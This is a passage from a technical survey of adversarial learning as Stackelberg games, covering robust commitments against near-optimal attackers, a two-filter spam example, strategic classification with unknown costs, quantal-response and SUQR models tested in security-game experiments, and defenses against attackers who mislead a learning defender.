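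Once δ passes 0.1, no mixture of the two filters rules out disguised spam. The provider then does best with B, and its robust loss jumps from 3 to 5, the worst-case value. Gan and colleagues prove that V(δ) changes continuously while δ is below Δ but may jump at Δ or beyond. A provider can keep filter A if it expects mistakes worth up to 0.09, but has to replace it if that limit rises to 0.11.

The robust commitment can be much better than both of the usual ones. At δ = 0.05, it guarantees the provider a loss of at most 2.98, compared with 5 for worst-case training and 9.76 for the strong equilibrium commitment. Gan and colleagues show the same in a game with three actions a side and payoffs between 0 and 1, where the robust strategy guarantees the leader 1/2 and the other two guarantee only 1/4. In their example, two of the follower's replies are tied whatever the leader does, so Δ is 0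 and the strong equilibrium strategy already fails if the follower breaks the tie against the leader. The two-filter game has a positive Δ and still produces gaps at least this large. As a fraction of the game's range of 8, the worst-case filter's guarantee is worse than the robust one's by 0.25, and the strong equilibrium's by 0.85.

When an attacker replies almost optimally, an analyst cannot always ignore replies that are never best. Suppose the spammer had a third kind of message, with a gain of 4.95 against A and 0.9 against B. Whatever mixture the provider uses, some other message gains more, so an analyst who assumes exact rationality can delete the third kind from the game. But against A, it gains the spammer only 0.05 less than the best message, so a spammer who replies almost optimally might send it. If it does enormous damage, deleting it removes the reply that the provider should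 worry about.

Δ is also hard to interpret when the attacker has millions of possible messages. Two messages that differ by a comma will usually gain the spammer the same amount under every filter, so no commitment makes either one the best reply by any margin, and Δ is 0. This is harmless if the two messages also cause the learner the same loss, because the learner can then count them as one reply. The theorem is therefore most useful for a short list of distinct attacks.

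### Errors in the learner's estimate of the attacker's gains

A learner sees only what an attacker does, so a perfectly rational attacker with unexpected aims can look irrational. Suppose the provider estimates that, against filter A, the spammer gains 5 from plain spam and 4.9 from disguised spam, when the true gains are 4.94 and 4.96. Each estimate is wrong by only 0.06, but disguised spam is now the spammer's better choice. The spammer sends it, and the provider loses 10 instead of the 3 it expected. Judging by its own estimates, the provider concludes that the spammer made a mistake and gained 0.1 less than it could have.

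This works in general. Write Ĝ for the learner's estimate of the attacker's gain, and suppose that it is never wrong by more than ε. If r is truly the best reply and r′ is any other, then

$$\hat G(q,r)\ \ge\ G(q,r)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ G(q,r')-\varepsilon\ \ge\ \hat G(q,r')-2\varepsilon.$$

So in the learner's version of the game, a rational attacker's reply earns it at most 2ε less than the best reply would. If the attacker also makes mistakes worth less than δ, the shortfall is less than δ + 2ε. Gan and colleagues conclude that a learner with imperfect estimates should compute the robust equilibrium of the estimated game with δ + 2ε in place of δ. For the provider that wants to keep filter A, Δ = 0.1 allows errors of up to 0.05 in each estimate if the spammer makes no mistakes.

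Gan and colleagues study a learner that estimates both sides' payoffs by trying every pair of actions repeatedly and observing the payoffs with noise. The number of trials grows with 1/ε². If single observations of the spammer's gain vary between 1 and 5, their formula gives about 16,000 trials of each of the four combinations to bring every estimate within 0.05 with 95% confidence. A provider could run that many trials in a simulation, but in practice it almost never sees what a spammer earns. More data does not always help either, because V(δ) can jump. When δ is at least Δ, Gan and colleagues construct games in which, for any given number of trials, every learning method has at least a one-in-three chance of falling short of the robust value by 1/2.

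### Finding the robust commitment

To find a strong equilibrium, a learner can take each attacker reply in turn, compute the lowest-loss commitment that makes it a best reply, and keep the best result. Each step is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The robust version is harder because the learner must choose which set of replies will be δ-optimal, and n replies have about $2^n$ subsets. The exact algorithm of Gan and colleagues goes through all of them, which is practical only when n is small.

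They also prove that it is NP-hard to find a commitment within 1/(2n) of the robust optimum in every game, so no fast algorithm can do this unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. In the games used for the proof, the leader must play some of its actions often enough to keep certain harmful replies out of the δ-optimal set, but playing an action too rarely to be useful lets in another harmful reply. The leader must therefore use each action substantially or hardly at all. Choosing which actions to use amounts to a problem known to be hard, in which one must select from given groups of three items so that every item is in exactly one selected group.

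Gan and colleagues give an approximation algorithm whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. Its practical value is doubtful, because with 100 possible models, 100 replies and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound on its running time contains 100 raised to the power of about 265. When δ is well below Δ, the mixing argument is better, because it gives a commitment within δ/Δ of the optimum and takes little more computation than finding the strong equilibrium.

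### More than one attacker

A filter usually faces many spammers, whose gains may depend on one another's choices. After these followers see the leader's commitment, they play a game among themselves. That game can have several equilibria, which are combinations of choices where no follower gains by deviating alone. Li and colleagues argue that the leader then has much less reason to hope for the favourable outcome, because the followers may care a great deal which equilibrium they reach.

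In one example, two followers gain only if they make the same choice, and the leader loses whatever they gain in total. Under the leader's first option, the followers get 2 each if they agree on one choice and 3 each if they agree on the other. Under the second option, they get 1 each or 100 each. An optimistic leader takes the second option and expects to lose 2, but the followers have a strong incentive to coordinate on 100 each, and the leader then loses 200. A leader who prepares for the worse equilibrium takes the first option and never loses more than 6.

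Almost optimal play can also differ sharply from exactly optimal play, however small the errors are. In another example from Li and colleagues, each of two followers chooses a level of effort with no upper limit, and effort benefits them only if both make some. If either makes any, the other always gains by making a little more, so no positive level is a best reply, and the only exact equilibrium is for both to make no effort. The leader can then secure a payoff of 4. But if both make a very large effort, neither can gain more than a tiny amount by adding to it, and the leader can secure only 1. A leader who had optimised for the exact equilibrium would get 0. The leader's guarantee here does not approach its ideal value as the errors shrink to zero, unlike in the theorem of Gan and colleagues, which covers one follower with finitely many replies.

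Li and colleagues therefore define the robust leader's value as the limit for followers who are almost in equilibrium. They mainly study games in continuous time. There, they reduce the leader's problem to a game with exactly opposed interests and describe its value with a differential equation over probability distributions. The theory is incomplete, and they describe their application of the equation to the original Stackelberg game as heuristic because that game is unlikely to meet the technical conditions they need.

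### Small mistakes in the Stackelberg prediction game

A jump like the one in the two-filter game requires that a small change in the attacker's gain can go with a large change in the learner's loss. In the simplest case of Brückner and Scheffer's game, this doesn't happen. There the attacker's best reply lowers a message's score by $\|w\|^2/\rho_A$. If the attacker misses the best point in feature space by a distance d, the mistake costs it $\rho_A d^2/2$ on that message. The replies that cost less than δ therefore form a ball around the best one, and within the ball the score can fall by a further

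$$\|w\|\sqrt{2\delta/\rho_A}.$$

The learner can allow for this with a wider margin for spam. The extra width shrinks to zero along with δ, but slowly, because it is proportional to the square root of δ. With $\|w\|$ and $\rho_A$ both equal to 1, the best reply lowers the score by 1 and leaves the attacker a net gain of 0.5. A reply that gains 0.01 less, a 2% reduction, can lower the score by another 0.14.

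### Pessimistic two-level training

Benfield and colleagues drop the squared penalty that rules out ties in Brückner and Scheffer's game. Their attacker doesn't edit individual messages but controls the settings θ of a random generator, which determine how often each word appears in the spam. The learner solves

$$\min_w\ \max_{\theta\in S(w)}F(w,\theta),\qquad S(w)=\{\theta:\ f(w,\theta)\le\min_{\theta'}f(w,\theta')\}.$$

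F is the learner's loss on a fixed set of real messages plus the generated ones, and f is the attacker's loss, which is low when the classifier mistakes the generated spam for legitimate mail. The inner maximum is pessimistic about ties, meaning that if several replies are equally good for the attacker, the learner assumes the one that is worst for itself. Adding δ to the right-hand side of the condition that defines S(w) would make S(w) the set of almost optimal replies, but Benfield and colleagues consider only exactly optimal ones.

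Ties can be proved to occur in the model, because two different settings of the generator can produce the same message. These ties can't hurt the learner, since the same message causes the same loss. If the attacker generates only one message, no tie can matter, because each side's loss depends only on the message's score. Ties can matter when the attacker generates many messages, since two sets of spam may have the same total value to the attacker but cause the learner different total losses. The proof doesn't establish how often that happens.

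The tests used 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007 and about 3.2 million reviews of mobile phones and accessories from 1998 to 2014. Benfield and colleagues trained on the 2,000 oldest items in each dataset and tested on the rest year by year. On email, their classifier was generally worse than ordinary logistic regression up to 2001 and better only in later years. Each year from 2003, at least one of the settings they tried beat Brückner and Scheffer's method. On reviews, the new classifier did worse than Brückner and Scheffer's method at every setting from 2004 to 2006, but better at every setting from 2012 to 2014.

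The best results came when the attacker could generate 5% or 7.5% as much spam as the training set contained, and 25% gave the worst results on email in nearly every year. Performance also depended heavily on where the solver started, and the most reliable starting point was a generator that imitated real messages. The solver looks for points that satisfy necessary conditions for an optimum, so it may settle on spam that is not the attacker's best reply. Together, these points suggest that the model gives the attacker too much freedom.

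*Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what such freedom leads to. A spam email reads "Your account has been compromised! Click here to recover it". If the spammer rewrites it as a warning that the account is in danger, the classifier lets it through, and the attacker's loss is 0.869. A string of random letters also gets through, with a lower loss of 0.443, so an attacker that seeks only to evade the classifier will send that instead. No real spammer would, because nobody would click on it, so a classifier trained against this attacker is trained on the wrong kind of spam.

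To fix this, Benfield and colleagues require each altered message to stay similar to its original. They measure similarity by the angle between numerical representations of the two texts, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The reworded warning scores 0.992 and the random letters 0.735, so a threshold of 0.9 would permit only the warning. They report that the restricted model does better on average than the unrestricted one. The threshold is still a guess about the attacker. Providers could estimate it by comparing spam messages before and after alteration, but they rarely have the originals, so in practice they would have to try several values.

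### People whose costs are unknown

In strategic classification, the main uncertainty is often what it costs people to change their features. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, study a learner who must choose one classifier and keep it. A school system or financial regulator may be unable to try one classifier after another on people, as Dong and colleagues' learner does.

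They prove that even a slightly wrong cost can make a classifier fail badly. For any two different costs in a broad class, there is a population for which each cost has its own perfect classifier, but every classifier that is perfect under one cost is wrong about roughly half the people under the other. This can happen to the school that admits children from homes with many books. Suppose half of the families own 95 books and should be rejected, and the other half own 105 and should be admitted. At the earlier price of 0.05 a book, a family will buy up to 39 books for a place worth 2, so any cutoff from 135 to 144 separates the two groups perfectly. If a book really costs 0.04, a family will buy up to 49, so families with 95 books can reach all of these cutoffs and the school admits everyone. If the school instead assumes a price of 0.04 and the true price is 0.05, it sets a cutoff between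 145 and 154 and admits no one.

A smaller error in the price has the same effect if the two groups are closer together. But the result depends on a population built to fit the error. In a school where families own anywhere from 0 to 500 books, few would be in the range where the price determines the outcome.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld recommend that the learner choose a set of plausible costs and minimise the largest error over that set. If 20% of the families own 95 books and 80% own 105, a cutoff of 140 misclassifies nobody at a price of 0.05 and 20% of the families at 0.04. A cutoff of 150 misclassifies 80% at 0.05 and nobody at 0.04. A school that considers both prices possible therefore prefers 140, even if it thinks 0.04 is more likely. When the groups are equally large, every cutoff misclassifies at least half of the families at one of the prices, so preparing for both doesn't help.

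For classifiers that add up weighted features, they replace the count of errors with a loss that is easier to minimise:

$$\max\{0,\ 1-y\,(w^\top x+u_*\|w\|_*)\}.$$

Here y is +1 for people who should be accepted and −1 for the others, and $u_*\|w\|_*$ is the most that anyone can raise their score under a given cost function. The loss requires people who should be rejected to start that much further below the cutoff. The norm $\|w\|_*$ is large when the classifier puts heavy weights on features that are easy to change, so the learner has a reason to rely on features that are harder to change. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld give algorithms that approach the best worst-case value of a modified version of this loss, and the remaining error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps. The set C should be no larger than necessary, since a wide range of costs makes the learner more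 cautious and slows the algorithms down.

Their followers still see the classifier and respond to it perfectly. The school could instead treat an unexpected price as a mistake by the families. To a school that believes a book costs 0.05, a family that buys 49 seems to spend 2.45 on a place worth 2, a mistake of 0.45. Setting δ to 0.5 would cover that mistake, but it would also allow families to make unrelated mistakes in opposite directions. At a cutoff of 140, a family with 95 books may buy 45 more, at an apparent net loss of 0.25, while a family with 105 may not buy the 35 it needs, giving up an apparent net gain of 0.25. Under the δ-optimal analysis, the school could therefore be wrong about every family, compared with at most 20% of them if the only uncertainty is a price that is the same for everyone.

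## Predicting attackers who make mistakes

A learner that prepares for every reply within δ of the best treats all worse replies as impossible. With δ at 0.1, it prepares for a mistake that lowers the spammer's payoff by 0.09 but ignores one that lowers it by 0.11. People's mistakes probably become gradually rarer as the drop in payoff grows. A learner that knows roughly how quickly this happens can give each reply a probability and choose the model with the lowest average loss.

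### Quantal response

The usual formula for these probabilities is quantal response, a model that McKelvey and Palfrey proposed in 1995. If the learner commits to q, the attacker picks reply r with probability

$$P(r\mid q)=\frac{e^{\lambda G(q,r)}}{\sum_{r'}e^{\lambda G(q,r')}},$$

where G is the attacker's gain and λ measures how close to rational the attacker is. At λ = 0 the attacker picks every reply equally often, and as λ grows its choice approaches the best response. A reply that gains g more than another is $e^{\lambda g}$ times as likely, so only differences in gain matter. The size of λ depends on the units, and measuring gains in cents instead of dollars makes it a hundred times smaller.

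In the two-filter game, the formula gives these average losses for the provider:

| λ | Disguised spam against A | Loss with A | Disguised spam against B | Loss with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6.5 | 50% | 3.5 |
| 1 | 48% | 6.3 | 88% | 4.6 |
| 5 | 38% | 5.6 | nearly 100% | 5.0 |
| 20 | 12% | 3.8 | nearly 100% | 5.0 |
| 50 | 0.7% | 3.05 | nearly 100% | 5.0 |

The spammer's mistakes hurt the provider with filter A and help it with filter B, so A's loss falls and B's rises as the spammer becomes more careful. The losses are equal at a λ of about 9.2, and A is better only above that value.

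The strong equilibrium does badly here because the provider runs A with probability 20/21, which leaves the spammer exactly indifferent. Quantal response then predicts half plain and half disguised spam for any λ, and the provider loses 6.36 on average instead of the 2.95 it hoped for. Running A all the time is better than any mixture until λ reaches about 69. Above that, the spammer is careful enough that the provider does better by mixing in a little of B.

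The formula has a weakness when the attacker has many similar options. Suppose the spammer has two disguises that are equally good for it and equally bad for the provider. Quantal response counts them as separate replies, so the predicted share of disguised spam against A at λ = 1 rises from 48% to 64%. The λ at which A becomes the better filter rises from 9.2 to 16.1, although the second disguise doesn't change the payoffs available to either side. A real spammer can vary a message in millions of ways, so the prediction depends on how the analyst groups them.

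### Experiments with guards and gates

Most tests of these models use security games, in which a defender with a few guards protects many targets. The defender, in the learner's role, commits to a probability x of guarding each target. The attacker sees these probabilities but not where the guards will be on a given day. It gets a reward R if the target it picks is unguarded and a penalty P, a negative number, if it is guarded, so its expected gain is (1 − x)R + xP. Los Angeles International Airport has used software based on such a game to schedule its security staff since August 2007. The software's algorithm, DOBSS, assumes that the attacker best-responds.

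Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, tested that assumption on 218 people, who played 2,960 games in four settings modelled on the airport. Four conditions varied how much information players had about the guards. The study compared DOBSS with three versions of a new method and two simple baselines, which were to treat all options alike and to maximise the defender's worst result. The best version of the new method, COBRA, prepares for every reply that is close enough to the attacker's best one, and allows for people seeing unequal probabilities as more equal than they are. COBRA earned the defender significantly more than DOBSS, which in some cases did worse than a baseline.

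COBRA still has a cutoff beyond which it ignores mistakes. *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy Against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2011) used quantal response instead. The longer study, *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013), used a web game with eight gates, three of them guarded. Players saw each gate's reward, penalty and probability of a guard, then chose one to open. The study tested ten strategies on each of seven sets of payoffs, with between 80 and 91 people playing each of the 70 combinations. The players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and earned 50 cents plus a cent for each point.

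The quantal-response strategies beat DOBSS on six of the seven sets of payoffs and COBRA on five, with no significant difference on the others. In one set, COBRA's cutoff left a gate guarded at most 5% of the time because its reward of 1 and penalty of −10 made it look so unattractive. About 10% of the players opened it anyway, and the defender lost 6 each time they found it unguarded.

The strategy that maximises the defender's worst result did worse than the one based on quantal response on all seven sets of payoffs, because it doesn't account for which gates people prefer. But its results varied least from player to player, and its worst result was generally better than any other strategy's. Yang and colleagues ranked strategies by their average results. A defender who expects many small attacks would do the same, but one who fears a single catastrophic attack might prefer the worst-case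 strategy.

Plain quantal response can also leave the least guarded gate too exposed. In a further test with 80 people, Yang and colleagues gave this gate extra weight, on the theory that it attracts people more than its expected gain justifies. In two of four new sets of payoffs, the gate carried a large penalty for the defender, and more than 10% of players chose it under ordinary quantal response. The adjusted strategy guarded it better and did significantly better overall. In the other two sets, the penalty was small and the change made no significant difference.

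### Limiting the damage without predicting the attacker

In 2012, Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed a method called MATCH that assigns no probabilities to mistakes. It lets a mistake cost the defender more only if it also costs the attacker more. In terms of the learner's loss L and the attacker's gain G, MATCH finds the commitment q with the smallest number ℓ such that, for every reply r,

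$$L(q,r)-\ell\ \le\ \beta\Big(\max_{r'}G(q,r')-G(q,r)\Big).$$

The learner's loss from the attacker's best reply can be at most ℓ. Any other reply can add at most β times what the attacker gives up by choosing it. Setting β = 0 gives worst-case training, and a very large β gives the strong equilibrium.

With filter A, sending disguised spam lowers the spammer's payoff by 0.1 and leaves the provider with a loss of 10, so ℓ must be at least 10 − 0.1β. With filter B, ℓ is 5 for any β. MATCH therefore selects A only if β is above 50, which means the provider accepts an extra loss of more than 50 for each unit the spammer gives up. Pita and colleagues used β = 1, so MATCH would select B.

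Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with quantal response in 8,823 games played by 363 people, again with eight gates and three guards. On 100 new sets of payoffs, MATCH was significantly better on 42 and quantal response on 6. A statistical test rejected quantal response's predictions of the players' choices on 83 of the 100. When they refitted λ separately for 15 of the sets, the estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39. MATCH was still significantly better on 8 of the 15, with no clear winner on the other 7. All 15 came from the 42 sets that MATCH had already won. The results therefore show that a poor choice of λ does not explain all of those wins, but they are weak evidence of how often a refitted model would win elsewhere.

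### Subjective-utility quantal response

MATCH's success could mean that predicting human mistakes is futile, or only that ordinary quantal response predicts them badly. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, found support for the second explanation. They kept the random choice but dropped the assumption that people calculate expected gains. In their model, subjective-utility quantal response (SUQR), a player gives target t the score

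$$\hat U_t=w_1x_t+w_2R_t+w_3P_t$$

and chooses it with a probability proportional to $e^{\hat U_t}$. The data determine the weights, which also absorb λ. From 33 people who played ten games, Nguyen and colleagues estimated −9.85 for the probability of a guard, 0.37 for the reward and 0.15 for the penalty.

Quantal response and SUQR predict different reactions to guards. Suppose the probability of a guard rises by ten percentage points at a gate with a reward of 2 and a penalty of −1. The expected gain falls by 0.3, and quantal response with λ = 0.76 predicts that the gate becomes 20% less likely to be chosen relative to any other gate. If the reward is 10 and the penalty −10, the expected gain falls by 2 and the predicted drop is 78%. SUQR predicts a drop of 63% in both cases, because in this model people's reaction to the guard's probability doesn't depend on the reward or penalty.

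SUQR's predictions passed the statistical test on 51% of 100 sets of payoffs not used for fitting, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response. A version of SUQR that also included the defender's reward and penalty passed on 44%, so the extra information did not help.

Nguyen and colleagues then ran more experiments, with 547 people and 11,102 games in total. The players included 27 experts who were current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. This table shows the number of payoff sets on which each strategy was significantly better for the defender. It includes the earlier comparisons by Yang and colleagues (with λ = 0.55) and Pita and colleagues.

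| Strategies compared | Players | First better | No clear winner | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response and DOBSS | Online workers | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Quantal response and worst-case | Online workers | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Quantal response and MATCH | Online workers | 6 | 52 | 42 |
| SUQR and MATCH | Online workers | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| SUQR and MATCH | Intelligence experts | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| SUQR and DOBSS | Intelligence experts | 19 | 3 | 0 |
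| SUQR and MATCH, 24 gates, old weights | Online workers | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| SUQR and MATCH, 24 gates, new weights | Online workers | 11 | 10 | 1 |

Against intelligence experts, the strategy for a perfectly rational attacker did worse than even a strategy that used weights learned from online workers. The experts did play better than the workers, with the higher expected gain in 34 of 44 games and a λ of 0.91 under ordinary quantal response, compared with 0.77 for the workers. With a λ of 0.91, an attacker is about 2.5 times as likely to choose an option worth one point more. Filter A is the better choice in the two-filter game only if the spammer favours plain spam by the same factor when it is worth just 0.1 more. The game's units are invented, but the spammer would still have to choose with a lot of care.

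The comparison between fitted and robust strategies is less clear. SUQR's lead over MATCH shrank when the players were experts, perhaps partly because only 27 took part, compared with 45 or more people in each of the other games, and smaller samples give fewer significant results. The lead also shrank when the number of gates tripled, and grew again after Nguyen and colleagues refitted the weights to 388 choices from the larger game. MATCH improved when it measured the attacker's mistakes by the SUQR score and used SUQR to choose β, and SUQR then beat it by only 5 to 3. But this version of MATCH needs the same fitted model as SUQR, so it is no longer an alternative to predicting behaviour.

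All of these players were shown the probabilities and chose from a short list for small sums of money. A spammer who uses software to try thousands of messages and keep the best may respond much more accurately than any of these players. But the software may also search badly, and neither quantal response nor SUQR was fitted to that kind of mistake.

### Poachers and repeated attacks

Fitted models suit poaching better than terrorism in some ways. De Nittis and Trovò (2018), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, explain that poachers attack often, put little effort into each attack and rarely watch the patrols for long. They are therefore likely to make mistakes, and they leave enough records for rangers to study them.

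In experiments with repeated games, players avoided heavily patrolled areas and went to those with moderate or low protection. But when researchers fitted SUQR to the data, the weight on patrol probability came out positive, as if players preferred areas with more patrols. SUQR could not represent the players' behavior because it is linear in patrol probability. A later model called SHARP replaces the straight line with an S-shaped curve, on which people exaggerate high probabilities and play down low and medium ones.

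SHARP also accounts for learning by the attacker. Players tended to choose a similar kind of target in the next round after a success and to avoid it after a failure. The model scores each kind of target in each round as the number of successes minus failures, divided by the number of attempts. It then adjusts the weights using the average score over all rounds so far. A spam filter would need a similar correction if spammers repeat whatever got through last week.

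### Careless applicants and a published cutoff

In strategic classification, exact best responses produce a pattern that a school could look for in its own records. The school in the earlier example wants to admit families with more than 100 books, and each family will buy up to 39 more to get a place. If the cutoff is 140, every family with 101 to 139 books buys enough to reach it, which leaves no family in that range and a large group with exactly 140. If the school finds a rejected family with 120 books, that family did not respond as the model assumes.

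Even a few such families can keep the cutoff from settling. Suppose there are equally many families at every number of books, and the school keeps choosing the cutoff that would have made the fewest errors on its latest applicants. If everyone best-responds, a cutoff of 140 makes no errors, so the school keeps it. But if one family in a hundred never buys books, some deserving families stay between 101 and 139 books, and the school can admit them without new errors by lowering the cutoff to 101. Families with as few as 62 books then buy enough to get in, so the school raises the cutoff again. The cutoff rises by one book at each revision until it reaches 120, then falls back to 101, and the cycle repeats.

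Noise can also change which cutoff is best. Suppose that half the families have 95 books and the other half 105, and that each decides whether to buy enough books to reach the cutoff according to quantal response. At a cutoff of 140 and the earlier price of 0.05 a book, buying is worth a net 0.25 to a family with 105 books and −0.25 to one with 95. At λ = 10, the school misclassifies 8% of the families. At λ = 1, it misclassifies 44%, because families in both groups buy about half the time. A cutoff of 105 misclassifies slightly fewer at λ = 1, 41%, and no deserving family has to buy anything. The cutoff of 140 produces fewer errors only if λ is above about 1.2.

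### Learning from past attacks

A learner can estimate λ from attacks it has already seen. Yang and colleagues use maximum likelihood, which selects the value that makes the observed choices most probable. If $N_r$ of N attackers chose reply r against a commitment q, the logarithm of that probability is

$$\log \mathcal L(\lambda)=\lambda\sum_r N_r\,G(q,r)-N\log\sum_r e^{\lambda G(q,r)}.$$

Any local peak of this function is also its highest point. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best λ makes the predicted average gain equal to the attackers' actual average gain. If a provider runs filter A and 400 of 1,000 spam messages are disguised, then $e^{0.1\lambda}$ = 600/400 and λ is about 4.1. The 95% range for a sample of that size is roughly 2.8 to 5.3. This is entirely below 9.2, so the provider should switch to B.

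The calculation requires knowing the spammer's gains. If these are unknown too, the data are not enough to estimate them separately from λ, because a careful spammer with little to gain behaves exactly like a careless one with a lot to gain. Predicting the spammer's choices does not require separate estimates, so Nguyen and colleagues could set λ to 1 and estimate only the weights.

De Nittis and Trovò describe a result showing that three well-chosen defender strategies can be enough to learn an attacker's preferences, provided that the attacker chooses every target often enough to measure. Under quantal response, the logarithm of the ratio between two targets' attack rates equals the difference between their scores. If each target's score is a linear function of the probability that it is guarded, the scores for n targets have 2n − 1 unknowns, because only differences between scores matter.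 Each strategy supplies n − 1 equations, so two give 2n − 2, which is one too few, and three are enough.

In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025) have the learner choose its actions partly to learn about the follower's costs. The learner knows the form of these costs but not their parameters, and the follower responds by quantal response with a known λ. Each round, the learner estimates the parameters from all the replies so far, then commits to the action with the highest Fisher information, a measure of how much the next reply is expected to narrow down the estimate. Chen and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values.

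The same idea applies to λ in the two-filter game, where the Fisher information of one message is the variance of the spammer's gain. If λ is 1, estimating it with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 240 messages with filter B and 40,000 with filter A, because the spammer's two possible gains under A are almost the same. If λ is 9.2, a standard error of 1 takes about 490 messages with A and 24 million with B, because almost every spammer who faces B sends disguised spam. A provider that has always run B can therefore tell that its spammers are not very careless, but not whether they are careful enough to make A the better choice. It can find out only by running A for a while, which raises its loss from 5 to about 5.6 if λ is 5.

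Chen and colleagues address this conflict with a second method, which weighs what an action would reveal against its cost. They prove that when both sides' costs are quadratic, the learner's choice approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium for a follower with that λ. In simulations, this learner converged faster than one that did not explore. The simulated followers obeyed the assumed formula, so these tests do not cover cases where the formula is wrong.

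*Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2021) trains a neural network to predict the defender's payoff directly from the defender's strategy, without choosing a formula for the attacker's behavior. The method then searches for the strategy with the highest predicted payoff. Żychowski and Mańdziuk tested it on 90 games about inspecting network traffic, with simulated attackers who followed quantal response, prospect theory (in which people misjudge probabilities and feel losses more than gains) or a tendency to see probabilities as closer to equal than they are. They report better results than existing methods against these attackers.

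The network predicted much better in small games. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and one round of inspections, its average error was at most 0.01 for 4 targets but between 0.10 and 0.23 for 128. The training data were also unusually good. For each game, the network learned from 5,000 past strategies and their exact payoffs, calculated from the simulated attacker's behaviour. A mail provider would have far fewer past filters to learn from, and only a rough idea of each one's payoff.

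### Attackers who mislead a learning defender

All these methods treat an attacker's replies as honest evidence of its aims and habits. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) show in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* what can happen when the attacker knows that the defender is learning. For example, suppose one guard protects targets A and B. The defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either target, while the attacker gains 3 at A and only 1 at B. If the defender knows these payoffs, it guards A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. The attacker then gains 0.75 on average at either target, and if it attacks A, the defender loses 0.25 on average.

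Now suppose the attacker behaves from the start as if A were worth only 1. The defender concludes that the targets are equally attractive and guards each half the time. The attacker then attacks A, which is consistent with its supposed aims. On average, it gains 1.5 and the defender loses 0.5. The defender cannot detect the deception, because an attacker who really valued the targets equally could behave in the same way.

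The defender's new strategy is the worst-case one, which it could have computed without learning anything. Gan and colleagues prove that in every security game of this kind, an attacker who can imitate any other attacker does as well as it can by leading the defender to a worst-case strategy. If that strategy guards every target some of the time but none all of the time, the attacker can do this by pretending that its gain equals the defender's loss. The theorem leaves out what both sides lose while the defender is learning, and it assumes that the attacker keeps up the pretence indefinitely afterwards. An attacker who wants quick gains may not find the effort worthwhile.

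The proof also relies on the fact that, in security games, guarding a target more always hurts an attacker who chooses it. The two-filter game is different because both sides prefer plain spam with filter A to disguised spam with filter B. A spammer who tricked the provider into using B would cut its own gain from 5 to 3, but it can still profit from a smaller deception. A provider that knows the true gains runs A with probability 20/21, and the spammer gains 4.81. If the spammer pretends it will send plain spam only if the provider always runs A, its gain rises to 5, and the provider's loss rises from 2.95 to 3.

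Gan and colleagues propose that the defender commit to a policy, a rule that fixes in advance what it will do after learning each possible set of aims. In their example, a defender who learns that the targets are equally attractive could guard A with probability 0.50 and B with 0.49. An attacker who really had those aims would then attack B, so the deceptive one must do the same, and it gains only 0.51, less than the 0.75 it would have got by being honest.

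The adjustment has to depend on what the defender has learned. If the defender lowered B's protection by one percentage point, to 24%, against an honest attacker, that attacker would switch to B and the defender's loss would rise from 0.25 to 0.76. The policy also has to cover all reports together, because if the defender adjusted its response to only one false report, the attacker could pretend that A is worth 1.01 instead of 1 and gain about 1.49.

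Gan and colleagues shift all payoffs so that none is negative, then divide what the defender gets by what it would have got from an honest attacker. They rate each policy by its lowest ratio over all possible attackers. For a finite list of attackers, they give a fast algorithm for finding the best policy, under which no attacker gains by lying. The same problem is NP-hard in general Stackelberg games.

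When the possible attackers are unknown, they suggest a simpler policy that borrows the quantal-response formula. The deception in the example works because the defender's strategy leaves two targets tied, and the attacker can count on choosing A. Under the new policy, the defender makes tiny changes to its strategy so that the best reply varies among the tied targets, favoring those that are better for the defender. An honest attacker loses almost nothing, since the targets are equally good for it, but an attacker who is only pretending that they are equal must sometimes attack one it does not want.

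In simulations with randomly generated attackers, a defender that ignored deception usually lost very little. The loss was large when the list of possible attackers always included one whose gain was exactly the defender's loss, because the other attackers could then imitate that one. The best policy recovered most of that loss, and the simpler one generally recovered part of it. A defender that can rule out such an attacker therefore loses much less to deception, but this type of attacker is natural to expect in a security game.

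## When the attacker sees the model imperfectly or not at all

If the attacker cannot see the learner's model, the two sides in effect choose at the same time, whoever moves first. The usual solution for such games is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither player could do better by changing only its own choice.

In the two-filter game, filter B is better than filter A against both kinds of spam, so the only Nash equilibrium is filter B with disguised spam, where the provider loses 5. A provider whose filter is visible can run A and lose 3, so visibility reduces its loss by 2. Running A in secret is the worst choice, because a spammer who expects B sends disguised spam and the provider loses 10.

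Letting the follower see the probabilities never hurts a leader who can commit to a random strategy. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, prove that the leader then does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, because it can always commit to its Nash strategy or choose another.

### Nash prediction games

Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, apply simultaneous choice to spam filtering. They keep the two cost functions of the Stackelberg prediction game but look for a pair of choices that satisfies

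$$w^*\in\arg\min_w C_L(w,\dot D^*),\qquad \dot D^*\in\arg\min_{\dot D} C_A(w^*,\dot D).$$

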